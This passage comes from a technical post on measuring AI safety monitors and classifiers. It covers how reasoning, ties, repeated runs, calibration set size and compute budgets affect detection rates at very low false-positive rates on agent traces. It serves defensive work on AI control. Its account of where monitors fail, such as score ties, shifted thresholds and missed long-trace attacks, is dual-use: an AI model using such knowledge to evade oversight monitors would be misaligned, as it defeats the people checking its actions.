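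Reasoning also corrected many mistakes. Before fine-tuning, and without reasoning, Llama-3-8B wrongly labelled 1,095 safe texts as unsafe. Reasoning fixed 705 of these errors but added 63 new ones, leaving 453. This is a large improvement at the default threshold of 0.5. At a 1% FPR, however, the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring benign cases, and the mistakes that remained after reasoning tended to score close to 1.

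One likely cause is that the model bases its verdict partly on text it has just written. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this with a model that answers questions about images. The model reasoned and answered several times, each time with its earlier reasoning and answers in its context. After one repeat, it gave its own answer a probability close to 100%, but its answers were no more accurate. A score taken after reasoning therefore partly measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning, and the fit can be close even when the reasoning is wrong.

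A short formula gives the cost when wrong and right flags are completely mixed. Suppose a share *b* of benign cases and a share *a* of attacks end up at the top of the ranking, in random order. A budget α smaller than *b* then allows flagging only α/*b* of them, so

TPR = *a* × α / *b*.

At its default threshold, the fine-tuned safety classifier with reasoning flagged 15.3% of safe texts and 76.9% of unsafe ones. If its scores ranked those flagged texts at random, its TPR at a 1% FPR would be about 5%. The measured TPR was 13.8%, so the scores still helped separate correct flags from false ones. On XSTest, a test set designed to expose exaggerated caution, random ranking would also give about 5%. The measured TPR there was 0%, compared with 78% without reasoning, because the highest-scoring safe responses scored at least as high as every unsafe one.

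### Scores in words and ties at the top

Many monitors write their score as a number, often because the model's provider doesn't give access to token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a verdict on each text and a confidence from 0 to 100. They then compared a score calculated from the verdict's token probabilities with one calculated from the stated confidence.

| Average TPR at 1% FPR | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
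|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated in words | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Token probabilities without reasoning did best by a wide margin. Reasoning halved the TPR of token scores but raised that of stated confidence, so the two performed about equally on average when the monitor reasoned first. But on one of the nine test sets, stated confidence after reasoning reached 29.0%, while token scores reached 6.7%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers the possible explanation that, in models that reason, uncertainty is spread along the chain of reasoning and the probability of the final answer token reflects only a small part of it.

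The wording of the prompt also affected the TPR. With reasoning, QwQ-32B had a TPR of 8.1% when the prompt asked only for a verdict. When the prompt also asked for a confidence, the TPR of the token scores roughly doubled to 16.8%, even though those scores weren't calculated from the stated confidence.

Stated confidence had a TPR of 0% on five of the nine test sets without reasoning, and on four with it. Yet the two kinds of score ranked texts similarly overall, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.81 (1 means identical order). Stated confidence failed at the top of the scale, where it takes few distinct values and many cases tie.

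Suppose a monitor scores traces from 1 to 10, and 3% of benign traces and 60% of attacks get a 10. Even the highest threshold gives an FPR of 3%, so a team limited to a 1% FPR can flag only a third of the 10s, chosen at random. The team catches a third of that 60%, or 20% of attacks.

This monitor's TPR at a 1% FPR could defensibly be reported as either 20% or 0%. Flagging a random third of the 10s gives 20%. Raising the threshold until the FPR is at most 1%, the rule Chegini and colleagues use, gives 0%, because only a threshold above 10 brings the FPR that low. A comparison between a monitor with many ties and one with few therefore needs to state how it treats ties.

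With a million actions a day, about 30,000 benign actions would get a score of 10, along with 12 of the 20 attacks. A team with 1,000 reviews a day could check one in thirty of these and would find an attack about every two and a half days.

Ties this common do occur. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses to prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, gave most solutions scores close to 10, while two of OpenAI's open models used much more of the scale. The number of ties at the top can therefore depend heavily on the scoring model, and a larger model won't necessarily produce fewer.

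A developer can ask for finer scores. The monitor prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) tells the model to use the whole range from 0 to 100, not just multiples of 5 or 10. Finer scores help only if they reflect real differences, and GPT-5's results suggest that a model can detect some differences between tied responses. When the researchers showed GPT-5 two tied responses side by side, in cases where the reference ranking preferred one, it almost always chose one and was right 78.5% of the time. A monitor could compare its top-scoring traces in the same way, although each comparison takes more compute.

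### Averaging repeated runs

Averaging several runs also breaks ties if the runs give different scores. Suppose that in the example two thirds of attacks score 10 on 90% of runs and 9 on the rest, while a tenth of benign traces score 10 on 30% of runs and 9 on the rest. No other trace scores above 9. A single run then gives a 10 to 60% of attacks and 3% of benign traces, as before.

If the monitor instead averages five independent runs and flags every trace with an average of at least 9.8, a trace needs at least four 10s to be flagged. The monitor then has a 92% chance of flagging an attack from the high-scoring group and a 3% chance of flagging a benign trace from the suspicious-looking group. Its overall FPR is 0.3%, and averaging triples its TPR at the 1% budget, from 20% to 61%.

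The gain depends on whether the monitor's false alarms are random or consistent across runs. If the same traces got a 10 on every run, the TPR would stay at 20%.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how repeated scoring affects ties. GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, scored four responses to each of about 1,700 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers counted its judgment as correct only if the best response alone got the highest score. Going from one run to eight cut the share of prompts with ties from 20.4% to 4.5% and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Three runs were enough for about 70% of the gain.

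That accuracy gain may overstate how much the ranking improved, because every tie counted as an error. Breaking two-way ties by coin flip could by itself have added up to 10 points to the single-run result. Fewer ties may still help a monitor with a strict review budget, since an extra threshold near the top can let it catch some attacks instead of none.

Averaging also matters for a monitor that reasons, because each run follows only one of many possible lines of reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this leads judges (models that score other models' answers) to spread their probability over fewer scores. Without reasoning, a single run can give a fine-grained score by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. That average did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Judges using this average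 did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 settings.

Averaging over several lines of reasoning can restore TPR even when the runs rarely disagree. In the worked example, two runs on the same benign trace disagree about giving a 10 only about 4% of the time, yet averaging triples the TPR. Na had a classifier reason repeatedly about the same inputs, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only about 5% of them. That overall rate doesn't show how much averaging would help, because the gain depends on whether the disagreements fall on the highest-scoring benign traces.

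### Where reasoning helped, and two partial remedies

On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations at a 1% FPR with reasoning and 26.6% without it. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at its default threshold. Even if it made all these mistakes with high confidence, it would keep a large share of its correct flags at a 1% FPR. On this set, reasoning also helped the other two models that reason by default, but it lowered the TPR of both fine-tuned hallucination classifiers.

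Reasoning can also help when a model can hardly do a task without it. On FinanceBench, which tests questions about financial documents, QwQ-32B was right on 60% of cases without reasoning, little better than chance, and on 90% with it. Its TPR at a 1% FPR rose only from 10.2% to 15.8%, but its TPR at a 5% FPR rose from 19.0% to 53.4%. On tasks like this, the model's scores without reasoning rank cases poorly, so reasoning has little room to make the ranking worse.

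Chegini and colleagues also averaged the scores each case received with and without reasoning. On CovidQA, this gave QwQ-32B a TPR of 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. The average can separate two cases that both score 0.99 with reasoning if one scores 0.9 without it and the other 0.55. Across the hallucination sets, the average matched or beat the better mode. It did less well on unsafe text, where it beat scoring without reasoning by at most 1.3 percentage points for three of the five general-purpose models and did worse by up to 3.1 points for the other two.

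The second remedy was a prompt that told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least, say, 90% certain. On a set of chatbot requests, this raised QwQ-32B's TPR with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, and that of K2-Think, another model that reasons by default, from 35.9% to 55.0%. Turning reasoning off still worked better overall. Both remedies require little compute compared with the reasoning itself, so a developer who wants to use reasoning has good reason to try them before concluding that reasoning makes the monitor worse.

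### Newer classifiers and judges

Tests from 2026 found the same weakness in other classifiers that reason. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a classifier with about 1.2 billion parameters that reasoned before giving a verdict caught 10.1% of harmful texts at a 1% FPR, while a classifier a third of its size that didn't reason caught 44.8%. The two also differ in design and original training, so reasoning may account for only part of the gap. In a more controlled test, Na trained one model both with and without reasoning. The two versions' F1 scores both rounded to 81.4, but their detection rates at a 1% FPR could still differ greatly.

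A second paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), examined a 3-billion-parameter classifier that reads text and images. After reasoning, 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, and at a 1% FPR it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Longer reasoning was no more likely to be correct (correlation −0.03), although the model may also reason longer on harder cases. On harmful requests, the classifier had a higher average F1 than a smaller one that did not reason.

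These results suggest that polarisation is common in small classifiers trained to reason about unsafe text. But the results are less independent than they seem, because both of Na's reasoning classifiers come from the GuardReasoner family, and Chegini and colleagues trained their own safety classifier on GuardReasoner data.

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest test of longer against shorter reasoning, rather than reasoning against none. It compares the low, medium and high reasoning settings of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open safety classifier from OpenAI. The classifier's average F1 was 90.5 at low (about 200 tokens per case), 90.0 at medium (about 570) and 82.0 at high (about 1,600). At least by F1, writing eight times as much made it clearly worse.

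In the same paper, Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained small models to decide when to reason. When one of these models reasoned, it corrected 23% of its verdicts and turned 17% from right to wrong. Reasoning raised F1 considerably on difficult policies but made little difference on easy ones. Even when F1 rises, TPR at a strict FPR could fall if some of the new mistakes are benign cases with very high scores.

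*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when they had to answer without reasoning. On difficult comparisons, the weaker models lost the most consistency, while a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly. Consistency is a different measure from TPR at a low FPR, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model would do better with reasoning off.

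None of these tests measured a frontier model reading long agent traces at a strict FPR. Chegini and colleagues used small models that are now old, and most of their texts were short. Signs of harm in an agent's trace may be spread over many steps, so that a monitor has to connect several actions before any of them looks suspicious. Monitoring may therefore be closer to FinanceBench than to spotting an unsafe request, and reasoning could help more than it did in most of these tests. Confident mistakes could also be more common, because a long trace contains more innocent details that a monitor could combine into a suspicious story.

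A developer can tell which effect is larger by also running the monitor without reasoning on the same test traces and comparing the results at the FPR that reviewers can handle. The monitor writes far less without reasoning, so the extra run adds little compute to the test.

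## How much data a low false-positive comparison needs

To compare a monitor with and without reasoning at a 0.1% FPR, a developer has to find the threshold that gives each version that FPR. Very few benign cases determine each threshold, so chance can produce a difference between the two versions as large as the gain the developer hopes to measure.

### Setting the threshold

The developer runs the monitor on *n* benign traces, sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the *k*-th highest. If no scores are tied, the monitor then flags *k* of the *n* traces, so a 0.1% FPR on 10,000 traces means *k* = 10. The measured FPR can only be a multiple of 1/*n*. *BioFirewall* (2026), which presents a biosecurity screen for genetic sequences, had 362 harmless sequences in its main test set, so its FPR could be 0.83% or 1.10% but not 1%.

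A developer can't measure the FPR on the same traces used to set the threshold, because the FPR on those traces is *k*/*n* by construction. If a developer puts the threshold just above the highest of 500 benign scores and reports a TPR "at 0% FPR", the FPR on new traces of the same kind will be about 0.2% on average, with a 5% chance of exceeding 0.6%. At 0.2%, the team in the running example would get 2,000 false alarms a day but could review only 1,000 traces.

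If the monitor is a trained classifier, the benign traces must also be absent from its training data. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of overlap between training and test data in face recognition, where a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. They removed people from a test set if the model had probably trained on their photographs. The share of genuine matches that the model missed then rose 3.6-fold at one false match per 10,000 comparisons, and 13.9-fold, from 1.4% to 19.1%, at one per million.

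Part of the rise came from genuine pairs that were harder to match, but at the strictest setting the threshold alone accounted for a factor of about four. The model had learned to tell apart the people in its training data, so very few comparisons between them scored high, and the threshold ended up too low. Even at the 99.9th percentile, false-pair scores for people in the training data and for new people differed by only 0.001, so a developer who compared typical benign scores would not have noticed the problem.

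Each monitor and each compute level also needs its own threshold. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and attack scores a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 gives an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 14%. Now suppose that longer reasoning adds 0.5 to every score, which leaves the ranking of the cases unchanged. At the old threshold, the TPR doubles to 28% and the FPR rises to nearly 0.5%. Raising the threshold to 3.59 brings the FPR back to 0.1% and the TPR back to 14%, so the extra compute hasn't improved the monitor. Keeping an old threshold can also hide a real gain, because averaging several runs usually narrows the spread of benign scores and the old threshold may then be too strict.

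### How far the true rate can be from the target

A threshold that flags 0.1% of the calibration traces will flag a different share of future traffic. To find out how different, replace each benign score with the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. For a random benign trace, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The true FPR at the *k*-th highest score is therefore the *k*-th smallest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a known distribution:

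true FPR ~ Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*).

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives a short proof of this for a family of methods that set thresholds on held-out data. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) explains that the result requires scores without ties, and calibration and future cases drawn independently from the same distribution.

The case *k* = 1 is easy to check by hand. The true FPR exceeds *x* only if none of the *n* calibration traces falls in the top share *x* of benign traffic, which has probability (1 − *x*)^*n*. For *n* = 1,000, this probability is 97.5% at *x* = 0.0025% and 2.5% at *x* = 0.37%. The table shows the effect of adding benign traces while keeping the target at 0.1%.

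| Benign traces (*n*) | *k* | 95% range of the true FPR | False alarms per million benign actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% | 25 to 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% | 480 to 1,700 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 0.07% to 0.14% | 670 to 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 810 to 1,200 |

The relative error depends almost entirely on *k* and is roughly ±1.96/√*k*. Dai and colleagues describe two rules of thumb based on this. The "rule of 30", from speaker recognition, requires at least 30 errors behind any reported rate. The looser "rule of ten" requires only 10, which gives an uncertainty of about ±62%. At a 0.1% FPR, these rules require 30,000 and 10,000 benign traces respectively, and at 0.01%, ten times as many.

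Many monitor tests are far smaller. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) had 164 tasks, enough for about eight false positives at a 5% FPR but only about two at 1%. It used 5% as its main operating point, citing the sample size as the reason. With *k* = 2 and *n* = 164, a threshold meant to give a 1% FPR could give between about 0.15% and more than 3%.

A developer who must keep the true FPR at or below 0.1% can choose a threshold with a lower measured FPR. With 10,000 benign traces and the threshold at the tenth-highest score (*k* = 10), the true FPR exceeds 0.1% almost half the time. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score cuts that risk to 3% but also catches fewer attacks. With 1,000 traces, even a threshold at the highest score (*k* = 1) leaves a 37% risk. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 3,000 traces.

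An error in the threshold causes an error in the TPR. Monitor A from the AUROC example has a TPR of 21% at an exact 0.1% FPR. If its developer sets the threshold from 1,000 benign traces, the TPR at that threshold will be between 10% and 28%, no matter how many attacks the test contains. With 10,000 traces, the range narrows to 18% to 24%. Two developers who calibrated the same monitor on different sets of 1,000 traces could easily conclude that one had a better monitor than the other.

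### Comparing detection rates on the same attacks

The number of attacks also limits precision. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 100 positive cases for measuring one scanner's TPR, enough to estimate a true rate of 50% to within 10 points. Detecting a modest difference between two monitors usually takes more cases.

Suppose that a monitor catches 120 of 200 attacks, or 60%, and a version that reasons for longer catches 136, or 68%. If the two had faced different sets of 200 attacks, the standard error of the difference would be

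√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200) = 4.8 points.

The gain would be 8 points, give or take about 9, so it could plausibly be nothing. But if both versions read the same 200 attacks, the developer can count how often they disagree:

| | Longer reasoning catches it | Longer reasoning misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original catches it | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Original misses it | 22 | 58 | 80 |
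| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The 172 attacks on which the versions agree provide no evidence about which is better. If the extra reasoning made no difference, each of the other 28 would be equally likely to favor either version, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would be about 0.004 (the exact McNemar test). Comparing the versions on the same attacks also narrows the interval around the 8-point gain from about ±9 points to about ±5.

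Pairing helps because attacks differ in difficulty, and both versions tend to catch the easy ones. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. A developer would need about 170 shared attacks, or about 560 different attacks for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like this one.

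The same two detection rates can be much weaker evidence of an improvement. If the longer reasoning had newly caught 56 attacks and newly missed 40, the TPR would still have risen from 60% to 68%, but *p* would be about 0.13. A paper should therefore report both counts. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) does this for two classifiers. One was right on 13 cases that the other got wrong, and wrong on 7 that the other got right, for a *p* of 0.26. The paper treats this result as directional evidence only. It also estimates the share of false positives its system filtered out, but with only 21 false positives, the interval ran from 19% to 76%.

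Some disagreements come from the monitor's randomness. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that one reasoning classifier's verdict changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests. Its scores were so close to 1 that numerical noise decided some cases. A developer can measure this randomness by running the original monitor twice and counting the "newly caught" and "newly missed" attacks between the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test, comparing two samples from the same model.

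Scoring every attack several times reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance by a third. More repeats can cut it by at most two thirds in total, because they don't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. For a monitor that will run once per trace, the developer should average the outcomes of separate runs, counting an attack caught in three runs out of five as 0.6. Averaging the five scores before applying the threshold would instead measure a monitor that uses five times the compute.

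The McNemar test treats both thresholds as fixed. A *p* of 0.004 is good evidence that the second version catches more attacks at those thresholds, but one threshold may have a true FPR of 0.05% and the other 0.17%. At a single threshold, the TPR and FPR estimates are independent because they come from different cases, so a developer can draw an interval for each and combine them into a rectangle, as *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) notes.

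*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) describes how to combine the two errors into one interval. For a monitor, the developer would first calculate an interval for the FPR, then find the thresholds that correspond to its two ends, calculate a TPR interval at each threshold, and report the lowest and highest values from those TPR intervals. The final interval tends to be too wide if the FPR interval is very cautious, so the paper suggests tuning the FPR interval's confidence level to the data.

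### When traces are related

These formulas assume independent cases, but test sets often contain several traces of the same task. If a monitor misreads one task, it may raise a false alarm on every trace of it. For tasks with *m* traces each and a correlation ρ between outcomes within a task, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If the 200 attacks are ten versions each of 20 tasks and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The test then gives about as much information as 54 independent attacks, and the uncertainty of a 60% TPR grows from ±7 points to ±13. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with several questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

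Resampling whole tasks, a form of bootstrapping, accounts for these links. The developer draws tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Each drawn task includes all its traces and both monitors' scores. The developer then resets each monitor's threshold using the drawn benign traces and calculates the difference in TPR. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Dai and colleagues resample people in their face data in the same way and recalculate the threshold each time, so their intervals include the error in the threshold.

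With few benign cases, a properly computed confidence interval can be very wide. On a subset of 100 harmful and 100 harmless sequences, *BioFirewall* reports a TPR of 63% at a 1% FPR, which is one false alarm. Resampling whole groups of similar sequences gives a 95% interval of 45% to 98%. Any given group is missing from about 37% of the resamples, and when the group with the highest-scoring harmless sequence is missing, the threshold can drop sharply. The AUROC on the same subset was 0.992, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the TPR at a low FPR is precisely estimated.

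The bootstrap is limited at very low FPRs because no resample can contain a benign score higher than the highest in the original set. If a threshold produces no false alarms among 1,000 traces, it produces none in any resample, so the bootstrap interval for the FPR is 0% to 0%. Fogliato and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals near zero often fail to contain the true rate. They recommend the Wilson interval with a variance adjusted for related cases. This interval has a nonzero width even when there are no errors. For 0 false alarms in 1,000 independent traces, it runs from 0% to 0.38%.

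*A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011) instead replaced the jagged ROC curve with a smooth one before resampling. This usually gave shorter confidence intervals than an established bootstrap that also allows for error in the threshold. But the lowest FPR in that test was 10%, where there are plenty of benign cases from which to estimate the curve.

### Picking the best of many compute settings

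A developer who varies the length of reasoning and the number of runs may test ten settings. Suppose all ten have a true TPR of 60%. If each setting is tested on a separate set of 200 attacks, the best one would score about 65% by chance alone. If they all share one set, the errors partly cancel, but with as many disagreements as in the example above, the best setting would still score about 3 points above the average. If the baseline has only one setting, all of this chance gain would look like a benefit of extra compute.

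The cleanest remedy is to choose the setting on one set of traces and measure it on another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data. On the test data, the chosen probe was usually only slightly better than a typical one. The best of the 100 on the test data was often much better, and a team that selected on test data would have reported that probe's score. When comparing two designs, Kramár and colleagues used the best of 100 for each, so neither design had more chances to score well by luck.

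A developer without enough data for two sets can correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The McNemar result of 0.004 would stay significant with ten comparisons, at about 0.04, but not with twenty. The count must include every comparison the developer ran, including those left out of the paper. Before comparing pairs of settings, the developer can also test whether the settings differ at all, using the repeated-measures analysis of variance described in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026).

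### Benign test cases unlike the real traffic

More benign data narrows the interval around the FPR, but the threshold can still be wrong if the data differ from the prompts the monitor is used on. Karne set thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from one public collection of chatbot conversations. With *k* = 100, sampling error alone would usually leave the true FPR between 0.8% and 1.2%. On benign prompts from a second collection, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. Because the FPRs now differed between monitors, comparing the monitors at these thresholds on the second collection would have been unfair.

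The shift was much larger in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026), which tested a classifier that flags an agent's email if it resembles retrieved text too closely. The threshold allowed at most three false alarms on 192 legitimate replies, and there were none. On 192 legitimate replies written from new request templates, the classifier produced 15 false alarms with one language model as the agent and 69 with another. If the replies were independent and their source had not changed, the chance of 15 or more false alarms would have been below 1%.

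Length can have the same effect. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using only short prompts. One of their probes flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts in the test set and 82% of ordinary prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Another flagged 0.1% of the short prompts and 1.7% of the long ones. Agent traces also vary widely in length, and a monitor with longer reasoning may not react to long traces in the same way as one without.

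Where attacks are rare, developers can avoid much of this problem by calibrating on real traffic, which they don't need to label. In the running example, the share of actions flagged is nearly equal to the FPR, because at most 20 of a day's 1,000 flags can be attacks. Running the higher-compute monitor on all of that traffic would take a lot of compute, but a random sample of 100,000 actions would bring the error down to about 20%. The sample should span several days so that one unusual project doesn't dominate it.

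### Mislabelled cases at the top of the ranking

A few wrong labels barely affect AUROC, but they can badly distort the TPR measured at a strict threshold. Suppose that 12 of 10,000 traces labeled benign actually contain attacks, an error rate of 0.12%, and that the threshold is set to allow ten false positives. A poor monitor scatters the 12 across its ranking, so they hardly change its threshold. An excellent monitor ranks all 12 at the top, where they use up the ten allowed false positives. The threshold then sits among the scores of real attacks, which lowers the measured TPR, so extra compute could improve a monitor and still make its measured result worse.

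Benign sets can contain mislabeled examples. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found one in a sample of eight records, a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. The detector correctly flagged it, but this counted as a false positive because the request was labeled benign. In the face data of Dai and colleagues, the same photograph appeared under two names and so counted as a perfect match between two people. At a target of one false match in ten million, the model missed 72% of genuine matches before the team merged such duplicates and 3.6% afterward.

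The developer can read the highest-scoring benign traces and correct their labels, which is feasible because only a few dozen matter. The developer should check the top traces from every monitor in the comparison, since correcting only the new monitor's false alarms would favour it. Ideally, the reader shouldn't know which monitor flagged which trace. Dai and colleagues point out that deleting everything above some score instead would remove correctly labelled traces along with the mislabelled ones and make results near the cutoff look too good.

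### Extrapolating beyond the data

A developer with 10,000 benign traces may want a threshold for an FPR of 0.001%, at which the traces would contain a tenth of a false alarm. Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate it. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cut-off *u* approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If a share *q* of benign scores exceeds *u*, then

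FPR(*t*) ≈ *q* × [1 + ξ(*t* − *u*)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, a negative ξ means scores have an upper limit, and at ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential decay. The developer estimates σ and ξ from the scores above *u* and solves for the threshold *t*. *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) uses this kind of fit to keep a detector's false-alarm rate steady as its scores drift.

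The cut-off is hard to choose because a high one leaves few scores to fit, while a low one lets ordinary scores determine the shape of the fitted tail. Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than 40 procedures for choosing it in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*. They also note that the tail can approach its theoretical limit very slowly as the cut-off rises. For normally distributed data, ξ is 0 in the limit, but the fitted ξ is negative in practice.

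Small errors in ξ can cause large errors in the estimated FPR far from the data. Suppose the developer fits the top 200 of the 10,000 scores, so *q* = 2%, and estimates ξ = 0. With 200 scores, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the true value could easily be 0.14 or −0.14. The fit puts the threshold for a 0.001% FPR at *u* + 7.6σ. If ξ is really 0.14, the FPR there is 0.011%, eleven times the target. If it is −0.14, no benign trace can score that high, and the threshold is stricter than necessary. This calculation treats σ as known, but in practice it is also uncertain.

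Monitor scores also break the assumptions in ways that changing the cut-off can't fix. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 have no smooth tail to fit. Token probabilities pile up near 1, although converting them to log-odds may help. The most serious problem is a rare kind of benign trace that doesn't appear in the sample. Suppose 0.005% of benign traces are authorised security tests, and the monitor scores all of them as clear attacks. A sample of 10,000 traces has a 61% chance of containing none. The fitted curve would then fall smoothly to 0.001% and below, but the true FPR would stay at 0.005% or more at every threshold low enough to catch similar attacks.

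Longer reasoning may make this failure more likely, because it can make the monitor confident that a benign action it was unsure about is an attack. Before relying on a fitted threshold, the developer can test it on 100,000 actions from unlabelled traffic, where a true FPR of 0.001% would produce about one false alarm. If the monitor flags ten actions and reviewers find no attacks among them, the fit is wrong.

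## What counts as equal compute

A compute-matched comparison gives every monitor the same inference compute budget per case. Without one, a developer may have good evidence that longer reasoning raises a monitor's TPR from 60% to 68% at a 0.1% FPR, but not know whether the reasoning was a good use of compute. If it took ten times the compute, a different monitor with that larger budget might have reached a TPR of 75% at the same FPR. The developer also has to choose a unit for compute, and that choice can change which monitor performs best.

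### Operations, tokens, money and waiting time

The unit closest to the physical work is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For every token that a language model reads or writes, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, in which the model processes text without any training, therefore takes about

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens.

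Suppose that two monitors, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, each read a 10,000-token trace and write 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Both process 12,000 tokens, but the small one uses 1.92 × 10¹⁴ operations and the large one 7.68 × 10¹⁴, four times as many. With as many operations as the large monitor, the small one could process 48,000 tokens, enough to read the trace and write 38,000 tokens of reasoning.

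For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only the parameters the model uses for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, one of the monitors Pramod and colleagues used, has about 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion for each token, so it needs fewer operations than the 8-billion-parameter model above. The formula also omits most of the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text, and it roughly doubles the total for a typical 8-billion-parameter model reading a 60,000-token trace.

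Money is the natural unit for a developer who buys access to models. Providers usually charge several times as much for an output token as for an input token, although both take about the same number of operations. Two monitors that use the same number of operations can therefore differ widely in price if one uses mostly input tokens and the other mostly output tokens. Prices also change, so a comparison in dollars goes out of date sooner than one in operations.

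Waiting time depends on whether the developer splits the reasoning into parallel runs. A model can read many tokens at once but writes them one after another, so at 100 tokens a second, 38,000 tokens of reasoning take more than six minutes. Ten parallel runs of 3,800 tokens each finish in 38 seconds and use about the same number of operations if they share the work of reading the trace. Six minutes is acceptable for an overnight audit but far too long for a monitor that has to approve each command before it runs.

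### Counting what the monitor reads

A count of reasoning tokens alone can miss most of the work, because monitors often read far more than they write. Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the cost of monitoring one trace:

cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × runs × tokens written).

Both token counts are totals over every point where the monitor gives a score. The formula multiplies only the tokens written by the number of runs, so it assumes that repeated runs share the tokens read. By this formula, Pramod and colleagues' monitors were not matched in compute, because the two models they accessed through a provider gave one score at each point instead of five.

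Reading the trace uses more compute the more often the monitor repeats it. For example, a monitor might give a score after every step of a 50-step trace, with 400 tokens in each step.

| What the monitor reads at each step | Tokens read in total | Total with a 20-token verdict per step | Total with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current step | 20,000 | 21,000 | 70,000 |
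| The whole history | 510,000 | 511,000 | 560,000 |

The same reasoning more than triples the first monitor's token count and adds about a tenth to the second's. A server can avoid most of the rereading by storing intermediate results for text it has already processed. The second monitor then needs far fewer operations, and reasoning becomes a large part of its total. A paper that reports the extra compute for reasoning as a percentage should state whether it counts text whose results were stored.

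*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a monitor gains from reading more context. Eight models judged 4,897 tool calls by agents doing security testing, and had to reject calls that went beyond what the user had authorised. Professional penetration testers had labelled 7.7% of the calls as violations. Each model judged every call with five different amounts of context. The table gives results for three of the models, with FPRs calculated from the published precision and recall.

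| Model and context | Cost per 1,000 calls | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, user's request | $1.38 | 79% | 10% |
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier tool calls | $3.22 | 87% | 7% |
| GLM-5.2, full transcript | $6.01 | 86% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, user's request | $1.15 | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, full transcript | $3.83 | 63% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, user's request | $2.03 | 81% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full transcript | $8.07 | 44% | 3% |

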